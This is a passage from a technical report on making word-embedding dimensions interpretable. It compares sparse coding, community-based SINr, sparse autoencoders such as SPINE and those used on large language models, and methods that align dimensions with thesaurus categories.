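where |D|² is the sum of the squares of all the dictionary's entries. The last term does the job of NNSE's limit on the length of the atoms. Faruqui and colleagues set τ to 0.00001, a value that kept the atoms close to length 1. The problem isn't convex, which means that training can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

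Ordinary gradient steps on this objective take too long to produce real zeros, so they used a rule that decides at every step whether an entry should be zero. For each entry, the program keeps the average ḡ of all the gradients of the reconstruction error so far. It then sets the entry to

- 0, if |ḡ| ≤ λ
- −sign(ḡ) × (ηt / √G) × (|ḡ| − λ), otherwise

where η is a step size, t is the number of steps so far and G is the sum of the squared gradients. For GloVe they used λ = 1. If ḡ is −0.8, making the entry larger would improve the reconstruction, but not by enough to pay for the penalty, and the entry is 0. If ḡ is −1.3, the entry is positive and proportional to the excess of 0.3. An entry at zero can become active again later, because the program works out each new value from the running average and not from the old value.

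The non-negative variant also sets an entry to 0 if the rule's result is below zero, so an average of +1.3 would give 0 as well. The dictionary keeps its negative numbers because it couldn't rebuild the negative entries in GloVe without them.

In the binary variant every entry is 0 or 1, so a column is the set of words marked 1, the closest an embedding can come to a list of category members. Searching for the best binary codes is intractable, because 100,000 words and 1,000 columns give 100 million unknowns. Faruqui and colleagues instead took the non-negative codes and changed every non-zero entry to 1. They print some word groups from the binary table, such as "dress, shirt, ivory, shirts, pants" and a list of years from the 1960s and 1970s. But they made these groups by clustering the words' whole vectors, so the groups show that similar words have similar codes but are little evidence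 about any single column.

### How many words share a column?

Faruqui and colleagues recoded four dense embeddings. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the share of zeros, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

| Dense embedding | Columns before | Columns after | Zeros | Active columns for the average word | Active words in the average column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
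| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | 270 | 9,000 |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | 240 | 8,000 |
| Global Context | 50 | 500 | 98% | 10 | 2,000 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% | 67 | 7,000 |

(Global Context vectors come from a neural network that uses both the nearby words and the whole document. The multilingual vectors come from matching words across translated texts.)

A GloVe code has 270 active atoms, which saves very little because any 300 linearly independent atoms can rebuild a 300-number vector exactly. By comparison, people asked to list a thing's properties usually name 10 to 20, according to research cited in Andrews (2015), *Compressing Word Embeddings*.

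The columns are not very selective either. If a category has 200 members and a column is active for 9,000 words, the column's precision for that category is at most 200/9,000, or about 2%. Looking only at the largest entries can avoid this problem, but it brings back the arbitrary cut-off that zeros were supposed to remove. It also doesn't work for the binary version, where all active entries have the same value.

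The average word in the 500-column table has only about 10 active columns, which looks much better, but three animal words have 102 active columns in common. Each of those words must therefore have at least ten times the average. That is possible if most other words have very few active columns, but then the average is a poor guide to the words a reader is likely to look up. Some of the shared columns may stand for narrower properties, such as being furry or living on farms, and others may be near-copies of each other. The penalty should discourage copies, since one well-placed atom incurs a smaller penalty than several badly placed ones, but because the problem isn't convex, training may never find that atom. The plotted codes also allow negative entries, so two words that share an active column may have opposite signs in it.

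Andrews limited the number of words per column directly, whereas NNSE's user has to keep adjusting λ and the number of columns until the table has a reasonable number of active entries. Andrews trained a small network to re-encode GloVe vectors and kept only the largest 6.75% of each column's values in every batch of 16,384 words. With 1,024 columns, a column is active for about 8,800 of the 131,072 words in the vocabulary, and a word has about 69 active columns.

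For "motorbike", one of the strongest columns had the top words "vehicles, vehicle, cars, scrappage", and another had "wear, trousers, dresses, jeans". A third column, subject to the same limit, had "kool, electrons, pulpit, efta".

### What happens to performance

Faruqui and colleagues compared the sparse codes with the dense originals on one similarity test and six classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The sparse codes scored 4.2 points higher on average across the four embeddings and all the tasks, and the binary ones scored 4.8 points higher. The main exception was SimLex-999, which tests whether words are similar and not just related. Skip-gram's score on it fell from 43.6 to 41.7.

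Some of this gain probably comes from the extra columns. The classifiers were linear, so they multiplied each column by a learned weight and added up the results. Since x is roughly Da, any linear rule for the dense vectors has a near-equivalent for the sparse ones, which also allow many rules that the dense vectors don't. Two simpler ways of making GloVe and the others sparse, which kept the original number of columns, lowered the average from 71.0 to 69.0 and 69.8, while the overcomplete codes raised it to 75.2. For GloVe, performance also rose steadily with the number of columns up to 3,000 and then levelled off. A similarity test has no learned weights that could use the extra columns, which may be why skip-gram's score fell on that test, though GloVe's rose by two points.

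Andrews's 1,024-column codes matched GloVe on most similarity tests, but their accuracy on a large set of analogies was 52.5%, against 67.1% for GloVe. With 4,096 columns and a tighter sparsity limit, it fell to 37.6%. Andrews attributes the drop to the way analogies are solved, which involves subtracting one word's vector from another's. The difference between two non-negative codes usually has negative entries, so it is unlike the vectors in the table. When Andrews used the dictionary to turn the codes back into dense vectors, accuracy recovered to about 62%, so the codes still contained the information.

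### Columns made from communities

All the recoding methods inherit whatever the dense embedding got wrong. *SINr* (2021) leaves out the dense stage and builds its columns from the co-occurrence counts. It treats the vocabulary as a network in which each word is a node and each link carries the number of times two words occurred near each other. Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, describe a later version, which first deletes the links between words that occur together less often than chance would predict. An algorithm called Louvain then divides the network into communities, groups of words with more links among themselves than one would expect from how well connected each word is. Every community becomes a column, and a word's entry in it is

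(total weight of the word's links into the community) / (total weight of all its links)

A word with three equally strong links into one community and one into another has the entries 0.75 and 0.25, and zeros everywhere else.

In effect, SINr merges the columns of a count table. Suppose that "pie" and "sugar" form one community in the Wikipedia counts from the start of this report, and "computer", "data" and "result" form another. The entry for *cherry* in the merged food column is (442 + 25)/486, or 0.96, and for *strawberry* it is 0.99. *Digital* and *information* both get less than 0.01, and deleting below-chance links would probably reduce these entries to 0. Merging the columns and dividing by the totals separates *strawberry* from *information* much more clearly than the original sugar column, where their counts were close.

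Like the columns it replaces, the merged column still describes which other words a word appears with. Each word belongs to only one community but can be active in the columns of many others. In a table built from the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words, the strongest column for "mint" had the top words "tbsp, oregano, diced". These words share the topic of cooking, not the category of herbs, which would exclude "tbsp". The next strongest column was about guitars, because the corpus includes advertisements for guitars in mint condition.

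This table has 8,454 columns for 58,687 words, so the average community contains about seven words. In similarity tests it scored 0.66 on MEN and 0.62 on another set, close to word2vec's 0.72 and 0.65. Building it took less than a third of the processor time word2vec needed. Louvain has a setting that controls how many communities it finds, so the number of columns is partly the user's choice here too.

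Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023), in *Sparser is better*, tested how many active columns a word needs. They argue that a reader should be able to interpret both a single column and a whole word vector, and psychological experiments on listing and remembering features suggest a limit of about ten. They kept only each word's largest entries, from 250 down to 10, and set the rest to zero. Similarity scores held up until about 50 entries, and SINr's scores improved, probably because the weakest entries were noise. At 10 entries all the scores dropped, but much of the information remained.

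With 50 entries per word, the average column of the British table is active for about 350 words. With 10 entries, it is active for about 70. These columns are far more selective than those of the recoded GloVe, which are active for 9,000 words. Recall may be lower, however, because a word is dropped from a broad column if it has enough stronger entries in narrow ones.

Word2vec's scores also held up when Guillot and colleagues kept only the entries with the largest absolute values, until about 50 entries were left. Good scores after this kind of trimming therefore don't show that a table has meaningful columns. Replacing all the remaining entries with 1 separated the tables better. Word2vec's scores collapsed, while SINr kept most of its performance on the larger corpus. With SINr, one can learn a lot about a word just from which columns are active.

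### What the penalty rewards

The NNSE and SPOWV objectives do not refer to human categories. The reconstruction term makes words share a column if their input vectors have a common direction, and the penalty favours codes with small sums. Whether a column groups fruits together depends on how their vectors are arranged in the input and on which groupings have a small penalty.

Recent work describes more exactly which dimensions incur a small penalty. Researchers now use dictionary learning, the general name for finding atoms and codes together, to study the inside of language models, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) counts early experiments on neural embeddings among the foundations of that work. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) analysed an objective almost the same as NNSE's, with non-negative codes, atoms of length 1 and an absolute-value penalty.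 It adds only a constant vector to every reconstruction.

Dorrell proved that in an optimal solution, no column is active only when another one is, unless their atoms point in the same direction. For example, suppose that every dog word has the vector d, except "labrador", which has d + l, where d and l have length 1 and are at right angles. With d and l as atoms, "labrador" has the code (1, 1), which has a penalty of 2. If we replace l with an atom pointing along d + l, "labrador" has the code (0, 1.41), which gives the same vector with a penalty of 1.41. The solution with the lower penalty therefore has a zero for "labrador" in its dog column.

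The penalty therefore suits a flat list of categories much better than a taxonomy, in which every labrador is a dog and every dog is an animal. A table can't have a complete column at each level of a taxonomy. It can split a broad category into one column for each narrow category, or it can keep a broad column that omits the members covered by narrow columns. In both cases, the broad category loses recall because leaving members out lowers the penalty. Categories that exclude each other, such as mammals and fish, don't have this problem. Dorrell shows that they can be stable whatever directions their atoms have, provided that each column is inactive for at least half of the data.

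The theorem describes fully optimised solutions, and it doesn't cover the codes with negative entries that Faruqui and colleagues used in most of their tests. But it seems to hold in practice for non-negative codes. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of columns in a sparse dictionary that other researchers had trained on the internal vectors of the language model GPT-2, and found no violations on the kind of text used for training.

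The number of columns determines how far the splitting goes. If two atoms are active for a word, a new atom pointing straight at the word can rebuild it just as well with a smaller sum. With enough columns, some optimal table therefore gives each word at most one active column, and only words in the same direction from the constant vector need to share one. A typical vocabulary would then need close to one column per word. Faruqui and colleagues chose 3,000 columns for GloVe because that number did best on a word-similarity test among settings that made at least 90% of the entries zero.

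## What do sparse autoencoders change?

Like sparse coding, a sparse autoencoder rebuilds each vector from a few atoms. Sparse coding runs a separate search for each word's code, which lists the weights on the atoms. A sparse autoencoder instead learns an encoder, a single formula that turns any vector into a code in one step, and a decoder, which turns the code back into a vector. Each number in the code is the value of one unit, and each unit is a column of the new table.

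The example of fruits, vehicles and animals at 0, 60 and 120 degrees shows how a formula can replace the search. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of a word's vector with each group's atom, subtracts 0.5 and changes negative results to zero. A vehicle word of length 1 has dot products of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 with the three atoms, so its code is (0, 0.5, 0). If the decoder's vehicle atom has length 2, it restores the original vector. But the encoder has to use the same formula for every word. The code for a vehicle word of length 0.4 is all zeros, whereas a search with λ = 0.2 would still give it an entry of 0.3.

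### How SPINE computes a code

Subramanian and colleagues built such an autoencoder for word embeddings and called it SPINE, for "sparse interpretable neural embeddings". The program takes the 300 numbers of a finished GloVe or word2vec vector and adds random noise to each. With x for the noisy vector, it computes

z = cap(xW₁ + b₁)

x̃ = zW₂ + b₂

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The function "cap" changes values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and leaves other values unchanged. The vector z is the word's row in the new table.

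The decoder has to rebuild the original vector without the noise, which favours codes that don't depend on small details of the input. For GloVe, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 in each of the 300 entries, so a typical noise vector has a length of about 6.9. That is nearly as long as a word vector, which averaged about 7.2 in the GloVe table used in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). But the noise along any single direction is only about 0.4, so a unit that combines all 300 entries can still detect its words. Training with noise made the codes 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

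### Three losses

SPINE's training minimises the sum of three losses. The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the rebuilt vector and the original. The average sparsity loss looks at one unit at a time. If the unit's average value over all words is ρ and the target is ρ*, the unit adds

max(0, ρ − ρ*)²

to the loss, so it costs nothing to stay below the target.

A low average doesn't guarantee any zeros, though. Here are four ways for a unit to meet a target of 0.5 with four words:

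| | cherry | plum | car | truck | Average | Sum of Z(1 − Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Unit A meets the target with the same nonzero value for every word. The partial sparsity loss penalizes this by adding Z(1 − Z) for every value Z, summed over the units and averaged over the words. This term is 0 when Z is 0 or 1, and peaks at 0.25 when Z is 0.5. Its slope is 1 − 2Z, so training pushes values below 0.5 towards 0 and values above 0.5 towards 1. The cap is necessary because Z(1 − Z) is negative when Z is greater than 1, so without the cap, training could lower the loss without limit by increasing Z.

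The sparsity losses are the same for C and D, although C marks the fruits and D pairs a fruit with a vehicle. Only the reconstruction loss can be lower for C, and only if cherry and plum have similar vectors in the dense table. In this respect, SPINE depends on its input as much as sparse coding does.

The absolute-value penalty is the same for all four units, since the values add up to 2 in every row. It also doesn't depend on how the active entries are spread over the columns. Suppose a table has two units, and each word activates one of them with a value of 1. The penalty is the same whether all the words activate the second unit or half of them activate each unit. With a target of 0.5, the average sparsity loss is 0.25 in the first case and 0 in the second. When Subramanian and colleagues replaced their two sparsity losses with the absolute-value penalty, the columns were less coherent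 at the same reconstruction error.

### Settings and the price of coherence

SPINE was trained on 15,000 frequent words, with another 2,000 kept for choosing the settings. The best version had 1,000 units and a target of 0.15, with equal weight on all three losses. Adding the partial sparsity loss made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec, at comparable reconstruction errors.

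A target of 0.15 is not very strict. If all values were 0 or 1, a unit at the target would be active for 2,250 of the 15,000 training words, so its precision for a category with 200 members could be at most about 9%. The cap also causes a problem for anyone who reads only the top words, because all words with a value of exactly 1 tie for first place.

Faruqui and colleagues had tuned their sparse coding on word similarity. Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE on an automatic measure of topic coherence, which its designers had found to agree with human judgments. The most coherent settings reconstructed the dense vectors poorly, so they capped the reconstruction error and chose the most coherent version under that cap. SPINE then did far better than sparse coding when people looked for intruders among each dimension's top words. But this test measures something close to the coherence SPINE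 was selected for, and Subramanian and colleagues ran the sparse coding with 1,000 columns instead of the 3,000 that Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for GloVe. The result therefore supports the combination of method and tuning, and doesn't show how much the autoencoder itself contributed.

The codes remained useful for other tasks, though less consistently. SPINE's version of GloVe beat the original on all six classification tasks but not on the word similarity test. Its version of word2vec beat the original on only three of these seven tests, and the word similarity score fell from 68.4 to 62.8.

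With 2,000 or more units, the columns became more coherent and easier to interpret, but task results became much worse. With 500 units, the columns became less coherent. Subramanian and colleagues point out that with one unit per word, every column would be perfectly clear but the table would be nearly useless. A classifier could not apply what it learned about "cherry" to "plum", because the two words would share no active column. Coherence alone is therefore not enough to choose the number of columns.

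### From word tables to language models

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues used sparse coding to recode GloVe with non-negative weights. They looked at the first 20% of each atom's top words (usually around 100 words) and chose a label such as "vehicle", "fruit" or "royal". Fewer than 10% of the atoms had no recognisable meaning. Adding four times the "vehicle" atom to the vector of "hospital" gave a vector whose nearest word was "ambulance". The "vehicle" label was loose, since the atom's top words also included "parked", "accidents" and "mph".

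Two members of this team then helped apply the same method to BERT, which computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word at each layer. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, trained one dictionary on the vectors from all the layers. One atom stood for "left" in the sense of departing. In the input layer, its average value was no higher for "left" as a verb than for other uses of the word. By layer 4, its value alone identified the verb with a precision of 97.2% and a recall of 95.8%.

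In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder on a small one-layer transformer. They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 units, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. The follow-up, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), used up to 34 million units on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active per token on average.

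Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, list NNSE, SPOWV and SPINE in the same table as the autoencoders for language models. They connect these methods through superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. The three groups of words in a table with two columns are a small case of this. But the autoencoder for Claude uses the absolute-value penalty again, without SPINE's cap at 1 or its Z(1 − Z) term. Instead of limiting the length of each atom, as NNSE does, it multiplies each value in the penalty by the length of its atom.

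Researchers disagree about whether interpreting language models requires a learned dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 82% of the autoencoder units tested had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers, and randomly chosen neurons were harder to interpret than randomly chosen units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a set of features as autoencoders do. Even if they are right, this wouldn't imply that GloVe's columns have meanings. Neuron axes have a special role in a language model's computation because each neuron applies a non-linear function to its own input, and GloVe's columns have no such function.

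### The top-k rule

Many recent autoencoders have no sparsity penalty. They compute a value for every unit, keep the k largest and set the rest to zero. If four units have the values 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, then with k = 2 the code is (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0). An absolute-value penalty just strong enough to remove the 0.1 would also shrink the values it keeps, giving (0.8, 0.3, 0, 0). In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues use the top-k rule partly because it avoids this shrinkage and partly because k directly sets the number of active units. They took the rule from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey, which Subramanian and colleagues had also cited for the problem with average values.

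Zhang and colleagues had already objected to a fixed k for word vectors, because different words may need different numbers of atoms. A common variant lets the number vary by applying the limit to a batch of inputs instead of to each input. With k = 32 and a batch of 100 inputs, it keeps the 3,200 largest values across the whole batch, so one input may have 20 active units and another 50.

The top-k rule limits the number of active units per input, while SPINE's average sparsity loss limits each unit's average activation across inputs. The difference matters for semantic categories because even when few units are active per input, some units can be active for a large share of the inputs. Other units may never become active. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of units were dead in this way when they took no precautions. They reduced the share to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million units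 for GPT-4, partly by training the dead units to predict what the active ones failed to reconstruct.

### Units for sentences and passages

In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) applied the rule to E5, a model that turns a sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They trained an autoencoder on about 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences and kept 32 of its 12,288 units active for each sentence. The rebuilt vectors explained 92.6% of the variance in the originals. An autoencoder with a third as many units explained 91.4%, so the extra units improved reconstruction only slightly.

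With these numbers, the average unit is active for about 10,000 sentences. But the median unit was active for only about 38, or roughly 1 in 100,000. Most units therefore respond to very few sentences, and a small number must be active very often to raise the average.

GPT-4o-mini received the sentences with the highest values for a unit and output either a label or a statement that the sentences had nothing in common. Labels included "Critical Reception of Media" and "Reference to Number 21". A unit labelled "Rosetta & Rose Entities" covered both translation software and a school called Rosemont, which have little in common except the spelling of their names. The unit "Ajax" was active for the football club, a warship and the Greek hero.

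Shin and Kim also removed single units from a search query. In a query about a record for the longest jump, they set the unit "Jumping Activities" to zero. Most of the top results changed to records in other sports, but a sentence about the long-jump record holder Mike Powell stayed in fourth place. The unit was clearly related to jumping, but other units in the query's vector probably still carried some information about it.

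SPINE's trade-off between coherence and performance also appears in this newer work. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained autoencoders on the vectors of 8.8 million passages and half a million search queries. For each unit, GPT-4.1 mini saw the nine passages with the highest values and one passage for which the unit was inactive, and had to find the odd one out. They varied the average number of active units:

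| Active units per text | Odd passage found | Reconstruction error | Search quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 85.9% | 0.190 | 80% |
| 48 | 82.9% | 0.164 | 82% |
| 64 | 80.8% | 0.146 | 84% |
| 128 | 76.4% | 0.107 | 90% |

More active units preserved more of the dense vector, but each unit became less coherent. SPINE's trade-off came from the total number of units, which is the same in all four versions here.

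### What carries over to single words

The arithmetic works on any vectors, including those in a word table, but a word table gives an autoencoder far fewer training examples. SPINE was trained on 15,000 vectors. On that data, an autoencoder with Shin and Kim's 12,288 units would have almost one unit per word, which is close to the useless table with a column for every word. Gao and colleagues could use millions of units partly because they trained on vectors from 40 billion tokens of text.

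A word table gives "apple" one value in each column, but a unit in a language model may be active for "apple" in a recipe and inactive in an article about phones. To place the word in a category, a researcher has to choose how to combine the unit's values across occurrences, such as by taking the average, the largest value or the share that are non-zero. The largest value could put "apple" in a category because of a single odd sentence, while the average could hide a rare sense. Entering the word without a sentence doesn't fully solve the problem. Shin and Kim, for example, removed all sentences with fewer than five words from their training data, so a single word would be an unusual input for their autoencoder.

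Some units seem to respond to single words. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the token vectors of text-search models, with 16 of 32,768 units active for each token. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the units into three kinds. About a third were lexical, such as one that responds to "bridge" in any context. About 10% represented a narrow meaning, such as buying and purchasing. The majority covered a broad topic, such as software development or archaeology. The researchers reviewed 500 of these classifications and agreed with all of them.

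The lexical units can carry over to a word table fairly directly, but a column for "bridge" is as far from a semantic category as the pie column in the Wikipedia counts. The broad units group different words by topic, so "software engineer" and "source code" activate the same unit although only the first is a person. Clavié and colleagues may have units for categories such as fruits or metals, but their three kinds of unit don't distinguish words in the same category from words that only share a topic.

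### What an automatic label measures

If a language model labels a unit using only the inputs that activate the unit most, the label may not fit its other inputs. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a better procedure, in which the labelling model gets ten random phrases that activate a unit and ten that don't. They used an autoencoder with about 61,500 labels for the language model Llama 3.3 70B, but still had to write new labels for some units because the old ones were poor.

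Even a label that fits all the active examples can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automatic method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". In terms of the fruit example, this unit has high precision for "stop" but low recall, because it misses all the other uses. The problem gets worse in larger autoencoders, whose units tend to be more specific.

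*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a similar gap. To check precision, Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text that activated a few chosen units fitted their labels. The text fitted well when a unit's value was high and less well when it was low. The researchers had more trouble measuring how reliably a unit responds to all the text that fits its label, because it is hard to collect such text without bias.

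Human readers can also test whether labels are informative. Park, Kim and Ko gave annotators the labels and values of a passage's active units and asked them to pick the passage from ten. The annotators chose correctly 94.3% of the time, but the other nine passages were random, so knowing the general topic would often be enough to identify the right one.

None of these scores measures agreement with an independent list of categories. The labelling model can use whatever category best fits the examples, much as relabelling the fruit column "sweet things to eat" raised its precision to 5/5. It can also leave a unit unlabelled. Shin and Kim went further and labelled only units whose atoms had a low average similarity to the other atoms, so their labels describe a selected group. A list drawn up beforehand would include category members that a unit misses and categories that have no unit.

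Gao and colleagues collected 61 classification tasks with known answers, such as recognising the sentiment or language of a text, and found the single autoencoder unit that best predicted the answer to each. These units did substantially better than the best of the language model's own coordinates. Larger autoencoders generally scored higher, though they also have more units to choose from.

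## Can dimensions be given their meanings in advance?

Rotation, sparse coding and autoencoders all produce dimensions that people then have to name. One can instead choose the names first and fit the dimensions to them. This used to be normal practice. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, point out that before dense vectors took over, programs generally described texts by features people had chosen on linguistic grounds, such as words, parts of speech and grammatical relations.

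### Columns copied from dictionaries

Faruqui and Dyer (2015), in *Non-distributional Word Vector Representations*, built word vectors from WordNet, a thesaurus and several other lexical resources, without co-occurrence counts. They turned each property recorded in these resources into a column of ones and zeros. "Lioness" has a 1 in the column for the supersense noun.animal, "blood" has a 1 for the colour red, and "cannibal" has a 1 for disgust and another for fear. The table has 119,257 words and 172,418 columns, but the average word has only 34 ones. These figures imply about 24 ones per column, although Faruqui and Dyer report 15.

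The animal column meets every standard from the fruit example except exclusivity. It is active for exactly the words that the resource lists as animals, so its precision and recall are both 100%, but other columns record narrower categories of animal. These scores compare the column with the list it came from, so they don't show whether ordinary text contains such a category. A word that appears in none of the resources has no vector.

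The vectors did surprisingly well on SimLex-999, the stricter test of similarity, scoring 56.6 against skip-gram's 43.6. On WS-353, another set of word pairs, they scored only 44.6 against skip-gram's 65.6. A likely reason is that dictionaries record which words have similar meanings much more fully than which words are associated with the same situation. When Faruqui and Dyer appended their columns to skip-gram's, the combined table beat skip-gram alone on all five of their tests, so the dictionaries contain information that skip-gram had not learned from text.

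### Adding a thesaurus to GloVe's training

*Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2018) assigns a group of words from Roget's Thesaurus to each of GloVe's 300 columns. It changes the training so that the words in each group get large values in their column.

Let wᵢ be the vector of word i, cⱼ the vector of word j as a neighbour, and Xᵢⱼ the number of times the two occur together. The program minimises the sum, over all pairs of words, of

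f(Xᵢⱼ) × [ (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + dⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)² + k × (Σₗ g(wᵢₗ) + Σₘ g(cⱼₘ)) ]

The squared part is GloVe's ordinary loss, where b and d are the constants for each word and the weight f stops rare pairs from having too much influence. The two sums are new. The first runs over the columns l whose group contains word i, and the second over the columns m whose group contains word j. If a word is in no group, its sum is empty and adds nothing to the loss.

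The function g is ½ exp(−2x) for x below 0.5 and 1/(4ex) from there on, where e is about 2.718. It falls as x rises, so training can lower the loss by increasing a group member's value. Its slope determines how hard the program pushes:

| Value of a group member in its column | g | Upward push (before the factor k) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.36 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
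| 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A member with a value of 0 therefore gets a push more than 40 times as strong as a member that has already reached 2. Şenel and colleagues also tried exp(−x), which falls more slowly, but training did not converge properly.

The weight k sets how much the thesaurus counts relative to the text. They tried values from 0.02 to 0.4 and settled on 0.1. Above that, their interpretability score rose little, and above 0.3 it stopped rising. The score depends on which words rank highest in a column, and once the group's words are at the top, a larger k can't move them any higher. Accuracy on grammatical analogies fell as k increased.

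The new term removes the freedom to rotate the table, because it refers to particular columns. Even swapping two columns would now change the loss, whereas a swap leaves a sparsity penalty unchanged. But the term only raises the values of members. It doesn't lower the values of other words or produce zeros, so which other words end up near the top depends only on the text.

### Cutting 300 groups from Roget's Thesaurus

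Roget's Thesaurus arranges its words in a tree that divides into classes, then sections, and so on down to the smallest units, called categories. Şenel and colleagues first removed phrases and obscure words. Their program then walked down the tree one level at a time and counted the different words below each node. If a node had fewer than 452 words, they became one group. If it had more, the program examined the node's children instead, or kept its 452 most frequent words if it had no children.

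With a very high limit, the program finds a few broad groups that overlap heavily, and with a very low one it finds many tiny groups. With the limit set at 452, it found 566 groups. Şenel and colleagues dropped the 259 smallest, all with fewer than 38 words, and then the seven with the rarest words, which left 300.

The resulting groups are only rough categories. ARRIVAL, for example, contains "airport" and "return" but also "light", "complete" and "hit". The groups cover 16,242 of the 287,847 words in the vocabulary, and each covered word belongs to two groups on average. The new term therefore acts directly on about 33,000 of the word table's 86 million entries, or 0.04%.

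### Do other words follow?

GloVe's own loss should also raise the values of words that aren't listed, so the method should do more than copy the thesaurus into the table. Suppose that "battle", as a neighbour, has a value of 2 in the WARFARE column and 0.1 in some other column. "Army" often occurs near "battle", so training has to increase the dot product of their vectors. Adding 0.1 to army's value in the WARFARE column increases the dot product by 0.2, while adding it in the other column increases it by only 0.01. Training will therefore mostly increase army's value in the WARFARE column.

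"Army", "soldiers", "troops", "guerrilla" and "mujahideen" all reached high values in the WARFARE column, although none of them is in the thesaurus group. In the JUDGMENT column, "committee" and "academy" rose along with the listed words "award" and "review". Words rise because of the words they occur with, so they need not belong to the same category as the listed words. For example, the top of the FOOD column includes "eaten" and "cooked" as well as "bread" and "soup".

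A word with two meanings can bring unrelated words into a dimension. Şenel and colleagues looked for weak columns and found that the TASTE column had "polish", "artistic" and "elegance" near the top, together with "warsaw" and "kraków". The program had converted all text to lower case, so "polish" meaning refinement and "Polish" the nationality shared one vector, and words related to Poland ranked high in the column too.

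Five people took a word intrusion test on all 300 columns of both tables. They picked the intruder out of five words for 28% of the original GloVe columns and 71% of the new ones. Performance on other tests hardly changed. Analogy accuracy went from 71.0% to 71.2%, and the average correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.552 to 0.579.

A much simpler method makes the columns about as recognisable. Şenel and colleagues averaged the ordinary GloVe vectors of each Roget group and projected every word onto the 300 averages. They then scored how well the top words of each column matched the best-fitting of 110 separately collected categories. This baseline scored 65.0, compared with 65.2 for the trained table and 29.2 for the original GloVe. But the baseline solved only 12% of the semantic analogies, while the trained table solved 80%. The special training therefore mattered much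 more for keeping the table useful than for making its columns recognisable.

### Using both ends of a column

The Roget method leaves the negative end of each column without a meaning. Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues (2022), in *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts*, gave each end its own group, so that 300 columns can hold 600 groups. They called the method BiImp and applied it to word2vec, with groups from Roget or WordNet. Members of one group get an upward push and members of the other a downward push. (As printed, the formula would make the downward push grow without limit, so the program presumably applies g to −x at that end.)

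The two groups can be unrelated, in which case the program pairs them at random, avoiding only pairs that share words. They can also be opposites, such as male and female words. The usual measure of a word's gender association compares the word with the difference between the vectors of "she" and "he". For a set of professions, the values in a gender column agreed better with people's ratings of gender stereotypes than this measure did.

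A gender column can also be tested for exclusivity by deleting it and measuring how much gender information remains. In a table with one gender column and 299 columns for WordNet groups, deleting the gender column left neutral words with an average absolute cosine of 0.047 to the she–he direction. Random directions in 299 dimensions would give about 0.046, so little gender information was left by this measure. The result was less clear in a practical test, where a classifier guessed people's occupations from their biographies. The rate at which it recognised the right occupation differed between men and women by an average of 9.4 percentage points. A separate debiasing step reduced this gap to 8.7 points, and combining that step with BiImp reduced it to 6.6. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences between the biographies.

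Raising the weight of the push from 0.1 to 1 made the columns of the same table match categories better, but it lowered the vectors' accuracy on grammatical analogies from 66.6% to 45.6%.

### Words as the names of columns

A column can also be named after a single word. In the Roget experiments, Şenel and colleagues found that projecting GloVe onto 300 randomly chosen words raised the category score from 29.2 to 47.6, so even an arbitrary word is a better starting point for a readable column than one of GloVe's own axes.

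Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, made a sparse table whose columns have meanings chosen in advance. The method is sparse coding, but it takes its atoms from the dense table instead of learning them. Each atom is the vector of a word, and its column is named after that word. To choose the atoms, Templeton started from about 11,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives and selected 3,000 that were similar to many other words but not to each other.

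In early experiments grammar was mixed into all the columns, so Templeton added 11 grammatical atoms, such as the average vector of all nouns. The program first measures a word along these atoms, subtracts the result and finds a sparse code for the rest. The equation for "carbon" begins

carbon = 0.79 × nitrogen − 0.38 × CAPITALIZATION + 0.30 × fossil − …

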